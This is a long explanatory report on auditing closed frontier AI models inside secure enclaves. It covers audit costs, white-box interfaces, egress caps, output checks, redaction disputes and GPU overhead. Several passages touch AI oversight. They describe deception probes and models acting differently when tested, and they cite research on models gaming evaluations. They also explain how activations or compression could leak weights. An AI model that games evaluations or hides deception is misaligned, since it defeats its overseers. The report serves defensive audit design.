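| | Enclave on a CPU | Same number of CPU cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave, unrounded weights |
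|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

By Schnabl and colleagues' prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much per token (a word or part of a word) as the GPU. They summarise the cost as 2.2 times that of a CPU and 21.7 times that of a GPU, but the second figure compares the GPU with a CPU that has no enclave.

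Very little of this overhead comes from the enclave's protection. The enclave ran only 10% slower than the same number of unprotected cores, and it cost twice as much mainly because it needed a larger machine. The rest of the overhead comes from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version on confidential GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times, but they have not built one.

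If a model is too large for the audit enclave, the protocol lets its developer make a rounded copy inside an enclave, prove that the copy came from the full model, and have the auditor test the copy. Customers would then use the full model with the copy's result attached. An audit for dangerous knowledge could therefore miss knowledge that the full model has but that rounding damaged in the copy. In the prototype, the unrounded model scored 7.5 percentage points higher on general knowledge than the rounded one, though some of the difference came from other settings.

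Amazon runs the cloud and also vouches for the enclaves, as Google did in the Gemini pilot, but unlike Google, it did not make the model. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that everyone has to trust Amazon. They also say that memory encryption protects their design from physical attackers, but the Ritual engineer said that Nitro does not encrypt memory. If the engineer is right, this protection would require a different type of enclave.

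One proposal is to run the same audit on several companies' hardware, so that readers can choose whose attestation to believe. This would make the result more credible but the secrets less safe, because an attacker would need to break only one enclave to get the weights and the questions.

### A US government agreement

In March 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, signed a cooperative research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two will use PySyft and its successors to study how to evaluate AI systems when the model, the data or the benchmark has to stay confidential, for example because of intellectual property or national security.

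The agreement seems to be mainly about research methods. NIST expects it to inform voluntary standards, and its examples of what to measure are effects on productivity and the workforce, not dangerous capabilities. The announcement doesn't name any AI developer that has agreed to take part.

Demand may instead come from the law. MINT Research notes that from January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits. AVERI, which supported the bill, argues that such rules require security and privacy in audits but give little guidance on how to provide them. An auditor could meet the requirement without an enclave, so the law may promote auditing more than the use of enclaves.

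### Secrecy for the test, but no view inside the model

None of these projects let an evaluator see a closed model's internals. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI gained secrecy for the prompts but saw only the model's answers, which any API customer can see. An auditor using the Cambridge protocol would see even less, since the enclave releases only one overall result. The researcher in the 2024 trial could study the architecture of GPT-2, which is open to anyone.

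Trask and colleagues list reading and steering a model's activations among the reasons evaluators need the weights, but they did not try either. In principle, the two sides could jointly approve a program that returns activations instead of answers. But the allowlist would do little to make that program safe, because the sensitive numbers would be in the result the developer had agreed to release.

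## Studying a model's internals without receiving its weights

A developer could allow white-box tests by building a fixed list of operations on the model into the program that both sides approve, instead of running whatever code an evaluator brings. The evaluator would choose the prompts, the layers to examine and the settings, but the code that handles the weights would stay the same, so the developer could review it once instead of before every experiment.

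Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has proposed such an architecture. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) lists the operations it would permit: capturing activations, steering them, computing input gradients, and tracking which experts the model uses. Experts are parallel sections found in many large models, and a small router inside the model picks a few of them for each token. An input gradient measures how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. The list could reasonably be extended to include fine-tuning a copy of the model.

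### What each operation reveals

| Operation | What goes in | What comes out | Safety question | What it reveals about the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture activations | Prompts and a choice of layers | Activations, or a summary of them | Does the model internally register that it is in a test, or that its answer is false? | The width of its layers, and in some cases the weights |
| Steer activations | Prompts, a direction to push in and a strength | The altered answers | Does the model behave worse when it no longer detects a test? | Little, if only text comes out |
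| Compute input gradients | Prompts and the output to explain | A sensitivity figure for each part of the prompt | Which words made the model refuse or comply? | Combinations of weights |
| Follow expert routing | Prompts | The experts chosen for each token | Does the model handle dangerous requests in a separate part of itself? | How many experts it has and how many run at once |
| Fine-tune a copy | Training examples | Test scores before and after | Does the model lack a skill or only fail to show it? | Little, if the copy stays inside |

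Operations that each reveal little can reveal a lot when combined. The toy model from the first section computes *a* = 2*d*, *b* = 1*t* and the score 2*a* − 5*b*. Its input gradients are 4 for *d* and −5 for *t*. An evaluator cannot tell from the 4 alone whether the two weights along that path are 2 and 2 or 1 and 4. But captured activations reveal the first weight on each path, 2 and 1. The evaluator can then divide the gradients by these to get the other two weights, 2 and −5, and so recover the whole model without requesting any weights.

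Real models are far larger and mostly not this simple, but they contain many layers that only multiply and add. Such a layer turns a list of numbers *x* into *y* = *Wx*, where *W* is its table of weights. Suppose the layer takes in 8,000 numbers and the evaluator can capture what enters and leaves it. After 8,000 suitably varied tokens, about a dozen pages of text, the evaluator can put the inputs side by side in a table *X* and the outputs in a table *Y*, and solve

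*W* = *YX*⁻¹.

If the layer also outputs 8,000 numbers, this recovers 64 million weights, apart from rounding errors. An interface for closed models should therefore not release raw activations from both sides of such a layer.

Exposing only the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each block of the model reads and adds to, is much safer. The model does much more than multiply and add between one reading and the next, so an evaluator can't recover the weights simply by solving linear equations. The interface can also return less data. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a tool that returns a layer's activations either whole or reduced to a mean or a norm (a measure of their overall size). A norm may be enough to detect that something changed, but not to train a good probe. The total amount an evaluator may export depends on the controls at the enclave's exit.

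### The instrumentation interface

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, the 2026 conference paper linked to Pour Demain, combines these ideas in a complete design. The model runs on confidential computing hardware, and evaluators study it through an "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" that provides analytical signals but not the raw weights. Results leave through a governed exit, which limits how much an evaluator could extract. The paper also describes three deployment layouts that distribute trust differently.

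The design's formal threat model has to cover both a dishonest host, which memory encryption is meant to stop, and an evaluator who has permission to use the model and may send thousands of carefully chosen requests. The design is meant to bound the risk of extraction, not remove it, and the paper analyzes the risks that remain.

The paper rates the confidential computing hardware as "production-ready". This seems fair for ordinary business data but generous for the weights of a leading model, given how cheaply the TEE.fail researchers obtained Intel's attestation keys. The interface, which is meant to protect the weights from the evaluator, is a concrete design that still has to be built and tested, and the paper suggests a small pilot facility. Developers therefore do not yet know whether the scheme is safe.

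### Remote experiments on open models

Researchers already study open models remotely in a similar way. The US National Science Foundation funds the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which keeps large open models loaded on a computing cluster in Illinois. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, researchers with a US affiliation or collaborator can use the service for free.

The motive for NDIF was cost, not secrecy. A model with 530 billion weights takes up about a terabyte of GPU memory, more than most university groups can afford. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) surveyed interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 studied weak models, which scored below 40% on a standard knowledge test.

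Researchers use NDIF through a programming tool called NNsight. They first download a "meta" version of the model, which has its structure but not its weights, and write ordinary code against it. NNsight records each step in an "intervention graph", a list of operations and the points where they connect to the model. The code runs only once NDIF has received the graph, an approach called deferred execution. NDIF then runs the graph together with the real model and returns only the values that the researcher marked for saving. In one example, a researcher gives Llama 3.1 the words "The truth is the" and sets three numbers inside one layer to 10. The model then continues with a word like "lie" instead of "truth", which inverts the meaning.

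NNsight would need changes before it could protect a closed model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that users work with a copy of the weights and cannot access the originals directly. This stops users from damaging a model that others are sharing, but not from reading the copy. The project's web page, also called *NNsight and NDIF*, lists access to the model's parameters as a feature, which is harmless for weights anyone can download. NNsight also exposes the input and output of every layer, which is all that the calculation above requires. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that companies could feasibly adopt the system while keeping their weights secret, but they had not shown this.

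The UK AI Security Institute's vLLM-Lens offers researchers something close to a fixed set of operations. It is a plug-in for vLLM, a popular program for running language models. A researcher sends a prompt with a few extra settings, such as which layers to record or which direction to steer in, and gets back the answer and any activations requested. The announcement, *vLLM-Lens*, reports that recording one layer made the program about 20% slower. It also reports that testing three lie detectors on 371 role-playing samples took less than four and a half minutes with Kimi K2.5, an open model with a trillion weights.

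Pour Demain then ran vLLM-Lens inside enclaves on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights, using eight H200 GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that it worked, though about a third more slowly than without the protection. This is the best evidence so far that white-box tools can run on a very large model in an enclave. However, their company, Tinfoil, supplied the enclave platform, and they report speed measurements but no attempt to extract the weights. The connections between the GPUs were also unencrypted, because the H200 is a Hopper chip.

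The run probably covered only some of the listed methods. As released, vLLM-Lens works only with the residual stream, so unless Pour Demain extended it, the team could capture and steer activations but not follow expert routing. Input gradients would need still more work, because they are computed backwards from the output and vLLM is built to run models forwards.

### Fine-tuning inside an enclave

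No published enclave pilot seems to have included fine-tuning. In principle, the approved program could copy the weights within protected memory and train the copy on examples the evaluator had sent encrypted. It would then run the same test on the original and the copy, release both scores and erase the copy. The developer would not see the examples, and nobody could deploy the altered model.

Suppose the original model answers 10% of the questions about a hazardous procedure, and a copy answers 70% after training on 200 examples. The original probably already had the skill, unless the examples taught it to the copy. To check, the evaluator can use test questions that the examples do not answer, and can train a different model, known to lack the knowledge, on the same examples. If that model also rises to 70%, the copy's improvement is only weak evidence that the original had the skill.

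Full fine-tuning needs several times as much memory as running the model. A method called LoRA needs less because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. *vLLM-lens* can load such add-ons, according to its PyPI page, but an evaluator without the weights cannot train one for a closed model on their own hardware. The enclave would therefore also need a training program, which both sides would have to review.

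The evaluator's choice of training objective matters more for security than the examples do. An objective is code that calculates the score training is meant to improve, and researchers normally watch this score during training. An evaluator who can write any objective could therefore read the weights one at a time by defining the score as the value of a particular weight. A menu can follow the line that Charnock and colleagues draw between their top two access levels, offering fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data with a standard objective the developer has already checked and requiring a separate review for each custom objective.

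### A deception probe that never leaves

Suppose an evaluator wants to test whether a closed model's activations show when it is being deceptive. The evaluator prepares 400 prompts, half of which lead the model to deceive and half to answer honestly, and encrypts them for the enclave. For each of the model's answers, the program records the residual stream at one layer and averages it over the tokens, which gives a list *h* of, say, 8,000 numbers.

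The program uses half of the answers to build the probe. It subtracts the average *h* of the honest answers from the average *h* of the deceptive ones, which gives a direction *w*. The probe's score for any answer is then

*s* = *w* · *h*,

that is, each number in *w* times the matching number in *h*, all added up. The program also picks a threshold from the same half and counts an answer as deceptive if its score is above it.

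It then tests the probe on the other 200 answers. Say the probe flags 90 of the 100 deceptive answers and 5 of the 100 honest ones. The enclave releases an accuracy of 92.5%, a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, then erases the rest. If the answers average 100 tokens, the activations used to compute these figures take up 640 megabytes. The evaluator can learn practically nothing about the weights from the three percentages, and the developer has not seen the prompts.

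The evaluator needs both error rates, because the share of flagged answers that are deceptive depends on how common deception is. If the model deceives in one of every 1,000 answers in real use, then among 100,000 answers the probe will flag 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and 4,995 honest ones. Fewer than 2% of the flagged answers will be deceptive. A developer could not punish or block answers because the probe flagged them, though it might use the probe to choose which answers to read.

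The percentages also don't show the individual false alarms, which an evaluator would normally read. The probe may have learned to recognise role-playing instead of deception, for example, because the deceptive prompts asked the model to play a dishonest character. A researcher with access to the model would read the five false alarms and might see at once that they were all harmless fiction. If the evaluator receives only percentages, they have to think of this possibility in advance and include a set of honest role-playing prompts.

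### Exploration with a fixed menu

Many interpretability researchers would object to a menu of experiments written in advance, because it covers only the questions its designers thought of. Researchers often don't know what they are looking for until they see something odd, and then they need an experiment that nobody planned. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau (2024) argues for remote access to internals largely on the grounds that it would prepare society for problems nobody anticipated. NNsight accordingly supports all 217 basic operations in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, instead of a handful of approved ones.

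It is also unclear what a good menu would contain. Hurel and colleagues quote an earlier study of researchers' needs that found "little clarity" about which functions would be most useful. Some evidence comes from a trial in Germany, in which Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (*eDIF*, 2025) gave 16 researchers from seven European countries remote access to open models through NNsight for about six weeks. Two of the features they used most were activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another, and the logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. A menu could include both. But the organisers had chosen the participants partly because their experiments would work on the system, and several participants also analysed circuits (the chains of components behind a behaviour), which requires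 much more freedom.

A limited set of operations can be expanded. The vLLM-Lens announcement says that the tool covers a relatively small subset of techniques, but that AI coding agents can add new ones fairly easily. Inside an enclave, however, a new operation changes the program's measurement, so both sides have to approve the program again. The developer also has to consider what the new operation reveals in combination with the old ones. If each addition takes two days, an evaluator with three weeks will not be able to explore very much.

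Developers could instead review each experiment individually. Anthropic's researchers have used an internal tool, Garçon, to run arbitrary code on a model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues rejected that approach for NDIF because it is unsafe when many users share one copy of the model. An enclave used for a single evaluation would have its own copy, which would avoid that problem, but arbitrary code could still print out the weights. An intervention graph is easier to check than arbitrary code because it lists every operation and everything the researcher wants to save. Software could reject a graph that saves a weight directly. It would have more trouble catching one that first disguises the weight with arithmetic, so a person would probably have to review anything unusual.

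*Auditor in a box* makes a more speculative proposal, which is to replace the human go-between in an audit with a trusted language model on a trusted computer. Such a model could read the five false alarms inside the enclave and report that they were all fiction. However, both sides would have to trust it, and its written reports could also leak secrets.

Evaluators can also develop a probe on an open model, where they can inspect everything, and use the enclave only to test it on the closed one. NDIF recommends a similar approach to save money, with small experiments run locally and large ones on the cluster. Developing a probe on an open model works when the two models behave alike. The vLLM-Lens announcement cites research that found one model gaming its evaluations at 750 billion weights and another recognising tests at a trillion, but found neither behaviour in smaller models. Evaluators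 would therefore need to develop their probes on very large open models, and would still miss anything peculiar to the closed one.

The objection therefore seems right about discovery but much weaker for audits that test a stated claim, such as "this model does not behave worse when it thinks nobody is testing it". A menu with capture, steering and fine-tuning can test that claim quite well. For open-ended research on a closed model, an evaluator would probably do better working alongside the developer's staff on the developer's machines, though this would keep the evaluator's methods less secret.

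### Hiding the architecture

Developers want to hide a model's size and architecture as well as its weights. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that even the size of the weight file can be highly sensitive, and competitors would like to know how many layers a model has, how wide they are and how it divides work among experts. After the 2024 rehearsal with GPT-2, which left all of these details visible, Trask and colleagues wrote that they were working on hiding them through deferred execution and named NNsight as a possible tool.

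Deferred execution helps because the evaluator can write the experiment without holding the real model. But NNsight in its present form is poorly suited to this purpose, because the meta version leaves out the weights but shows the full structure, and the researcher's code refers to parts of the model by name, such as a particular section of layer 16.

A developer could combine deferred execution with a mock model, which would be small and unrelated to the real one. The mock would have, say, ten labelled places where the evaluator can read or steer activations. The evaluator would write the deception probe for "place 4" and debug it on the mock. Inside the enclave, a table that only the developer can read would map place 4 to a layer of the real model. The program would work out the size of *w* when it ran, so the evaluator would not need to know the length of *h*.

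This would work for the probe because the enclave releases only percentages. It would not work for an evaluator who received the activations themselves and could count them. Expert routing is even harder to study while keeping the architecture hidden, since the result is a list of experts. The enclave could rename the experts at random or report only how much the routing differs between two sets of prompts, though the evaluator would then learn less. The evaluator would also have to trust the translation table. If the developer connected place 4 to a layer where deception leaves little trace, the probe would fail and the model would look better than it should, so the evaluator should at least test all ten places.

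Nobody appears to have demonstrated this on a closed model. Two years after the GPT-2 rehearsal, Trask and colleagues' paper on the Gemini pilot still lists deferred execution that masks a model's architecture as part of "the next milestone".

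## Controlling what leaves the enclave

An evaluator can learn about the model only if some information leaves the enclave. Even the deception probe in the previous section released some, though only three percentages. The developer therefore has to decide how much information may leave, and what kind.

### How long a theft would take

If an enclave releases *k* results of *b* bits each, they carry at most *k* × *b* bits in total, whatever the program inside does. A percentage given to one decimal place has 1,001 possible values and takes about 10 bits, so the probe's three percentages take about 30 bits. A model with a trillion one-byte weights is 8 trillion bits, so a program that disguised weights as percentages would have to run about 270 billion times to get the whole model out.

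A limit on network traffic works in a similar way. Copying *S* bytes at *r* bytes a day takes *S*/*r* days. If the developer lets 100 megabytes leave each day, copying the trillion-byte model takes

10¹² / 10⁸ = 10,000 days,

or about 27 years. During a three-week evaluation, at most 2.1 gigabytes could leave, which is 0.2% of the file. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used.

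However, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that an attacker can shorten the copying time by compressing the weights. If the model still worked after tenfold compression, copying it would take 1,000 days instead of 10,000. An attacker with ten evaluators' logins, each with its own allowance, could reduce that to 100 days. The daily limit should therefore apply to the model as a whole, not to each evaluator.

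White-box researchers can exceed such a limit without trying to steal anything. Suppose the model has 80 layers, each producing 8,192 two-byte activations per token, or about 1.3 megabytes per token across all layers. An experiment with 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each produces about 655 gigabytes, nearly two thirds the size of the model. A day's allowance would cover 76 tokens, or a few sentences.

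| What leaves after 1,000 answers | Size | Time at 100 MB a day |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from all 80 layers, every token | 655 GB | 18 years |
| Activations from one layer, every token | 8.2 GB | 82 days |
| Activations from one layer, averaged over each answer | 16 MB | 4 hours |
| Text of the answers | 2 MB | Half an hour |
| One probe score per answer | 2 kB | 2 seconds |
| Accuracy and two error rates | 30 bits | Under a second |

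If the cap on data leaving the enclave is high enough to export the full set of activations, it is also high enough to export most of the weights. Summaries of the activations fit easily under a much lower cap.

### What a volume cap misses

Some secrets are very small. This model's layer count fits in seven bits, and a 256-bit decryption key would fit in nine sets of the probe's percentages. The program should therefore delete the key from memory once it has loaded the weights.

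Activations can also reveal weights, as the earlier calculation showed for a layer that only multiplies and adds. If such a layer has 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, recovering its 67 million weights takes 8,192 input–output pairs, or 268 megabytes. This is an inefficient way to steal a whole model, since the pairs are larger than the weights they reveal, but three days' allowance would be enough to reveal one layer. Hurel and colleagues cite work in which researchers outside the company have already recovered part of a commercial language model.

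Test results can be dangerous even if they reveal nothing about the weights. Hurel and colleagues give evaluation data and results no rating for model theft but a high rating for accidental exposure. A list of prompts that got past the model's safeguards may take up only a few kilobytes, but it would help anyone else trying to get past them.

### Restricting the program and the network

Outputs are easiest to control before the weights arrive, when both sides are reviewing the code. Reviewers can insist on a fixed format, such as three numbers between 0 and 100 with one decimal place, so the developer knows *b* in advance and can limit *k*. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends enforced formats like this, along with quotas and rate limits.

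Reviewers also have to look for unintended outputs. An error message may contain part of the memory, and the time a job takes can reveal a few bits of information. The program can avoid both problems by replying only "failed" when something goes wrong and by releasing all results at a fixed hour.

Releasing only aggregates, such as averages and totals, restricts the output further. In a diagram of the double-blind design by Trask and colleagues, the enclave sends aggregate metrics to the evaluator. In the Gemini pilot, however, AVERI's staff received the answers themselves, presumably because they needed to read them to judge whether they were harmful. Overlapping aggregates can reveal individual results. An evaluator who gets the average activations for 200 answers, and then for 199 of them, can work out the activations for the missing one.

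A cap on outgoing network traffic limits how much can leak if reviewers miss something. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* calls strict upload limits one of the simplest and most effective defences. The technology is fairly ordinary. *SNAS* (2026) describes how the data company Snowflake limits traffic from its sandboxes with a small program that assigns each outgoing packet an earliest departure time. Anthropic also limits outgoing traffic to protect its weights, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. The same paper suggests letting a message leave only if it answers an incoming request.

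The cap has to be outside the enclave, because an attacker who took over the enclave could switch off a limit inside it. The cap also has to count all traffic. A remote desktop that streams video at five megabits per second sends 18 gigabytes in an eight-hour day, 180 times the allowance in the example. An evaluator would need a text-only connection to stay under the cap.

Caps are especially useful in double-blind evaluations because the developer can count the bytes in an encrypted file of answers without being able to read it. Text also compresses far better than weights, and *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* argues that developers can therefore set tighter caps without harming honest users. It sketches a system in which the most capable model gives only very short answers to questions from a weaker model, which writes the full text. This system would not suit most evaluations, because the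 evaluator would mainly be reading the weaker model's writing.

### How statistics offices check results

Research data centres have much more experience checking results. Those that hold health records check every file before it leaves, according to DARE UK's *GRAIMATTER*.

The best-known test is a minimum cell count. Many British centres will not release a figure based on fewer than ten people. Suppose an economist's table gives average pay for 40 health workers in a town, of whom 25 are nurses, 12 are doctors and 3 are dentists. The checker removes the dentists' average. But if the table still shows the size of each group, the overall average and the averages for nurses and doctors, a reader can calculate the dentists' average, so the checker has to remove another figure or combine the dentists with the doctors. Other rules cover totals dominated by one large company, and regressions with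 almost as many coefficients as people.

Many centres have a second person check each output, since one checker can easily miss a problem like the dentists' pay. A tool called SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs) automates part of this checking. Researchers run their usual commands for tables and regressions through it, and it tests each result against the centre's rules. If a result fails, the researcher can remove it, let the tool blank out the problem cells, or request an exception and give a reason. A human checker then sees the result alongside the tool's assessment and makes the final decision. SACRO recognises only certain kinds of analysis, so a person assesses the rest.

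These procedures would work quite well for model weights. A similar tool inside the enclave could check the size and format of each result, keep a running total of what an evaluator has received, and refer anything unusual to two people. Evaluators could request exceptions in the same way as the economist.

A minimum cell count does not protect model weights. Averaging the incomes of ten people hides what each of them earns, but averaging activations does not hide a layer's weights. If a layer only multiplies and adds, the average of its outputs is exactly the output it would give for the average input. The average input and average output therefore reveal as much about the weights as any other input and its output. Averaging over many answers does help hide the evaluator's prompts.

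Statisticians want a regression to include many more people than coefficients, because a regression with equal numbers can reproduce everyone's data exactly. The rule is reversed for model weights, where a developer wants evaluators to have far fewer input–output pairs than the layer has inputs, and preferably none.

### Releasing something trained inside

Evaluators may also want to take out a probe they trained in the enclave. Health data centres have had similar requests from researchers asking to take out AI models they trained on patient records. Mansouri-Benssassi, Rogers and colleagues write in *Machine learning models disclosure from trusted research environments (TRE), challenges and opportunities* that existing rules for checking statistics do not handle such models satisfactorily.

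The British project GRAIMatter worked on this problem for eight months in 2022, and its recommendations for releasing trained models appear in *GRAIMATTER Green Paper* (Jefferson, Liley and colleagues, 2022). The general approach is to plan for release from the start, because some kinds of model are much riskier to release than others. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, contains its training records, so releasing it would release the patients' data. The project also developed software that simulates attacks on a finished model, for instance to test whether an outsider could tell that a particular patient was in the training data.

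Few centres can routinely check machine learning models before they leave the enclave. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* calls this work "very much a specialist activity". The University of Dundee's *GRAIMATTER guidelines and resources for AI model access* lists two posters from late 2025 on a follow-up framework, RELEASE-AI, so the guidance is still developing.

Health centres want to protect the training data, whereas an AI developer wants to protect the model itself. The developer can still copy the practice of attacking an output before releasing it. Its staff, or someone both sides trust, could try to recover secrets from the file the evaluator wants to export. A probe for one layer is a list of 8,192 numbers, or 16 kilobytes, and would probably reveal very little about the weights. It would reveal the layer's width, though, so a developer that kept its architecture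 secret might want to keep the probe inside the enclave and let the evaluator send in new prompts.

### Time for checking

People cannot check everything an evaluator might want to take out. Reading 1,000 answers at one a minute takes nearly 17 hours. A file of activations looks like random numbers, so checking it by eye would achieve little. The British statistics office once needed 15 working days for output checks, which would use up an entire three-week evaluation.

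A shorter delay, such as holding results in the enclave for a day, can give staff time to stop a suspicious series of requests before all the results have left. Staff need logs to notice such a series. Hurel and colleagues recommend recording evaluators' sessions and reviewing the pattern of their queries, but they make the developer alone responsible for the query review. In a double-blind evaluation, this could show the developer exactly what the evaluator is testing. A log of times, output sizes and hashes of the approved code would expose less, and staff could still use it to see thousands of small requests adding up to a large total.

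### Notes and memory

No filter can stop evaluators from remembering what they have seen. An evaluator who glances at a configuration file may recall the number of layers years later. Charnock and colleagues also worry about less definite knowledge, such as how a developer's engineers approach a security problem. An enclave that returns only three percentages gives evaluators little to remember, whereas a visitor to the developer's offices may overhear conversations or see systems unrelated to the evaluation.

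Written notes are easier to control. Charnock and colleagues suggest that visitors use devices managed by the developer and either leave their notes in escrow, with someone who holds them under agreed rules, or have lawyers review them before taking them out. A neutral escrow holder seems better than the developer's own lawyers, because a developer that reads the notes learns what the evaluator suspects. A court could also order the disclosure of an evaluator's notes, as a US federal court did when it made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach.

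Developers have to rely on confidentiality agreements and restrictions on future jobs to control what people disclose from memory. Some senior US bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators under strong restrictions could be less of a risk in some respects than the developer's own employees, who may be able to go straight to a competitor. Restrictions on future jobs may be hard to enforce in California, where several leading developers are based, because state law voids most contracts that stop people from changing jobs.

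### When the developer is the checker

A developer that checks the results of an evaluation of its own model has a strong interest in what they show, whereas the staff who check an economist's results usually don't care whether she finds that wages rose or fell. If the evaluator finds a hidden dangerous ability, the developer could withhold the evidence by claiming that it reveals the architecture, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether this was true.

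No such dispute over an enclave evaluation seems to have become public, but METR's recent work inside AI companies shows how one might unfold. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and said it was protecting confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

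METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on them. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Anthropic let METR publish a disagreement with it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), released the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is some evidence that the company did not use its redaction rights simply to hide bad news. Readers still have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR also has a reason to soften any complaints, because it needs developers' cooperation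 for future work.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions were not important to its conclusions. The report does not mark every omission. According to Charnock and colleagues, the companies could not approve or reject it. OpenAI had broader rights over the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, where it could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

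### Limiting the developer's veto

A developer has less opportunity to suppress a result if it has to agree to the release before seeing it. Under the double-blind procedure of Trask and colleagues, a developer that dislikes the score cannot then decide that the format reveals too much. This works well for the probe's three percentages, but less well for exploratory research, where nobody knows in advance what the output will look like. A developer could also still respond to a bad result by refusing to approve the next program.

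Charnock and colleagues want to limit the grounds for redaction when someone has to judge a result after it is produced. They point to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that would let a company remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not remove findings just because they are unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" seems too broad, because almost any bad finding could drive customers away. For enclave results, the two sides could agree on a more specific list of what can be removed, such as weights, architecture, training methods and instructions for causing harm.

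Charnock and colleagues also recommend that evaluators keep editorial control and state whether any redactions affect their conclusions. They discuss an exit clause that would let the developer block the findings altogether, in which case the public would learn little more than that an evaluation took place. Such a clause might persuade reluctant developers to take part, but they would be most likely to use it to block bad findings, which the public most needs to see.

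Even with a good list of grounds for withholding results, someone has to decide whether they apply. A neutral checker could do this after looking at what the developer wants to withhold and hearing the reason. Such a checker would be hard to find, because people who know enough to recognise a developer's trade secrets have often worked for a developer or may do so later. A human checker would also see both sides' secrets, which the two sides could avoid by using an AI model inside the enclave instead. But if routine results go out automatically, the checker would need to see only the few in dispute.

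Charnock and colleagues suggest that, in particularly serious cases, the evaluator could send a largely unredacted report to a government body. Officials who might act on the finding would then see it, while the developer's trade secrets would stay hidden from competitors. They acknowledge that this possibility could make developers less willing to take part voluntarily.

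## The cost of running frontier-scale models inside enclaves

Running a model inside an enclave is slower than running it on an ordinary server. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown at less than 5%, citing a 2023 NVIDIA post about confidential computing on the H100. They did not publish a measurement from the Gemini pilot. The text of NVIDIA's post does not contain the 5% figure. NVIDIA wrote only that speed stays "close to" normal when a job involves a lot of computation for each byte of input.

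Measurements of the overhead from 2025 and 2026 range from almost nothing to more than 60%. Most of the difference comes from how often the processors exchange messages.

### Where the time goes

A GPU in an enclave works on unencrypted numbers in its own memory, so its arithmetic runs at nearly full speed. The delays come from the encrypted connection to the CPU, which sends the GPU an instruction for each operation, such as multiplying two matrices. A language model can need hundreds of operations to produce one token. Asad and Grunseid found that sending an instruction to a B200 took 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it.

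If a model needs *n* instructions per step, where a step adds one token to every answer in progress, the enclave lengthens each step by about

*n* × 12 microseconds.

Asad and Grunseid checked this with a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model generating eight answers at once. Each step needed about 185 instructions, so the formula predicts an extra 2.2 milliseconds. The measured step time rose by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79. That is a 50% increase, but the percentage falls when the GPU has more work to do in each step, such as when it generates more answers at once.

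Software can avoid most of these messages by recording the sequence of instructions once, in what NVIDIA calls a CUDA graph, and having the GPU replay it on a single command. In an artificial test with 181 instructions per step, the enclave made steps 2.4 times as long without a recording but only 1.04 times as long with one. Real serving programs such as vLLM record the model in pieces, which is why the Qwen model still needed 185 instructions.

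Another delay occurs when the GPU copies each new token back to the CPU. On an ordinary server, the GPU works on the next step during the copy, but in an enclave the standard software makes it wait for the copy to finish. This wait cut the throughput (tokens produced per second) of an eight-billion-weight model running on SGLang, another serving program, by 34–39%. Asad and Grunseid then moved the copying to a separate worker program. With this patch and a few others, a 72-billion-weight model on one GPU ran almost as fast inside the enclave as outside it.

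Encrypting traffic between GPUs reduces the speed of those connections by 10–18% on the B200, and patches cannot remove this slowdown. How much it slows a model depends on how the developer divides the model among the GPUs. If every GPU holds a slice of every layer, the GPUs must combine their results after each layer. They exchange less if each one holds whole experts or handles its own set of conversations. MiniMax-M2.7, an open model with 229 billion weights, lost about 3% of its throughput when Asad and Grunseid sliced it across eight GPUs, but only 1.5% across four.

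GPUs exchange the most data while processing a prompt, because they handle all its tokens together. With 1,024-token prompts, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.4% of its throughput when its answers were 256 tokens long, but about 1% when they were 2,048 tokens long. Many safety tests require only a single word or letter as an answer, so evaluators may see losses closer to 14.4%.

Loading the weights is also slower, but the delay hardly matters. Asad and Grunseid measured between 3.5 and 10 gigabytes per second on the encrypted connection, depending on the test. Even at the lower speed, sending a trillion one-byte weights to the GPUs one after another would take less than five minutes.

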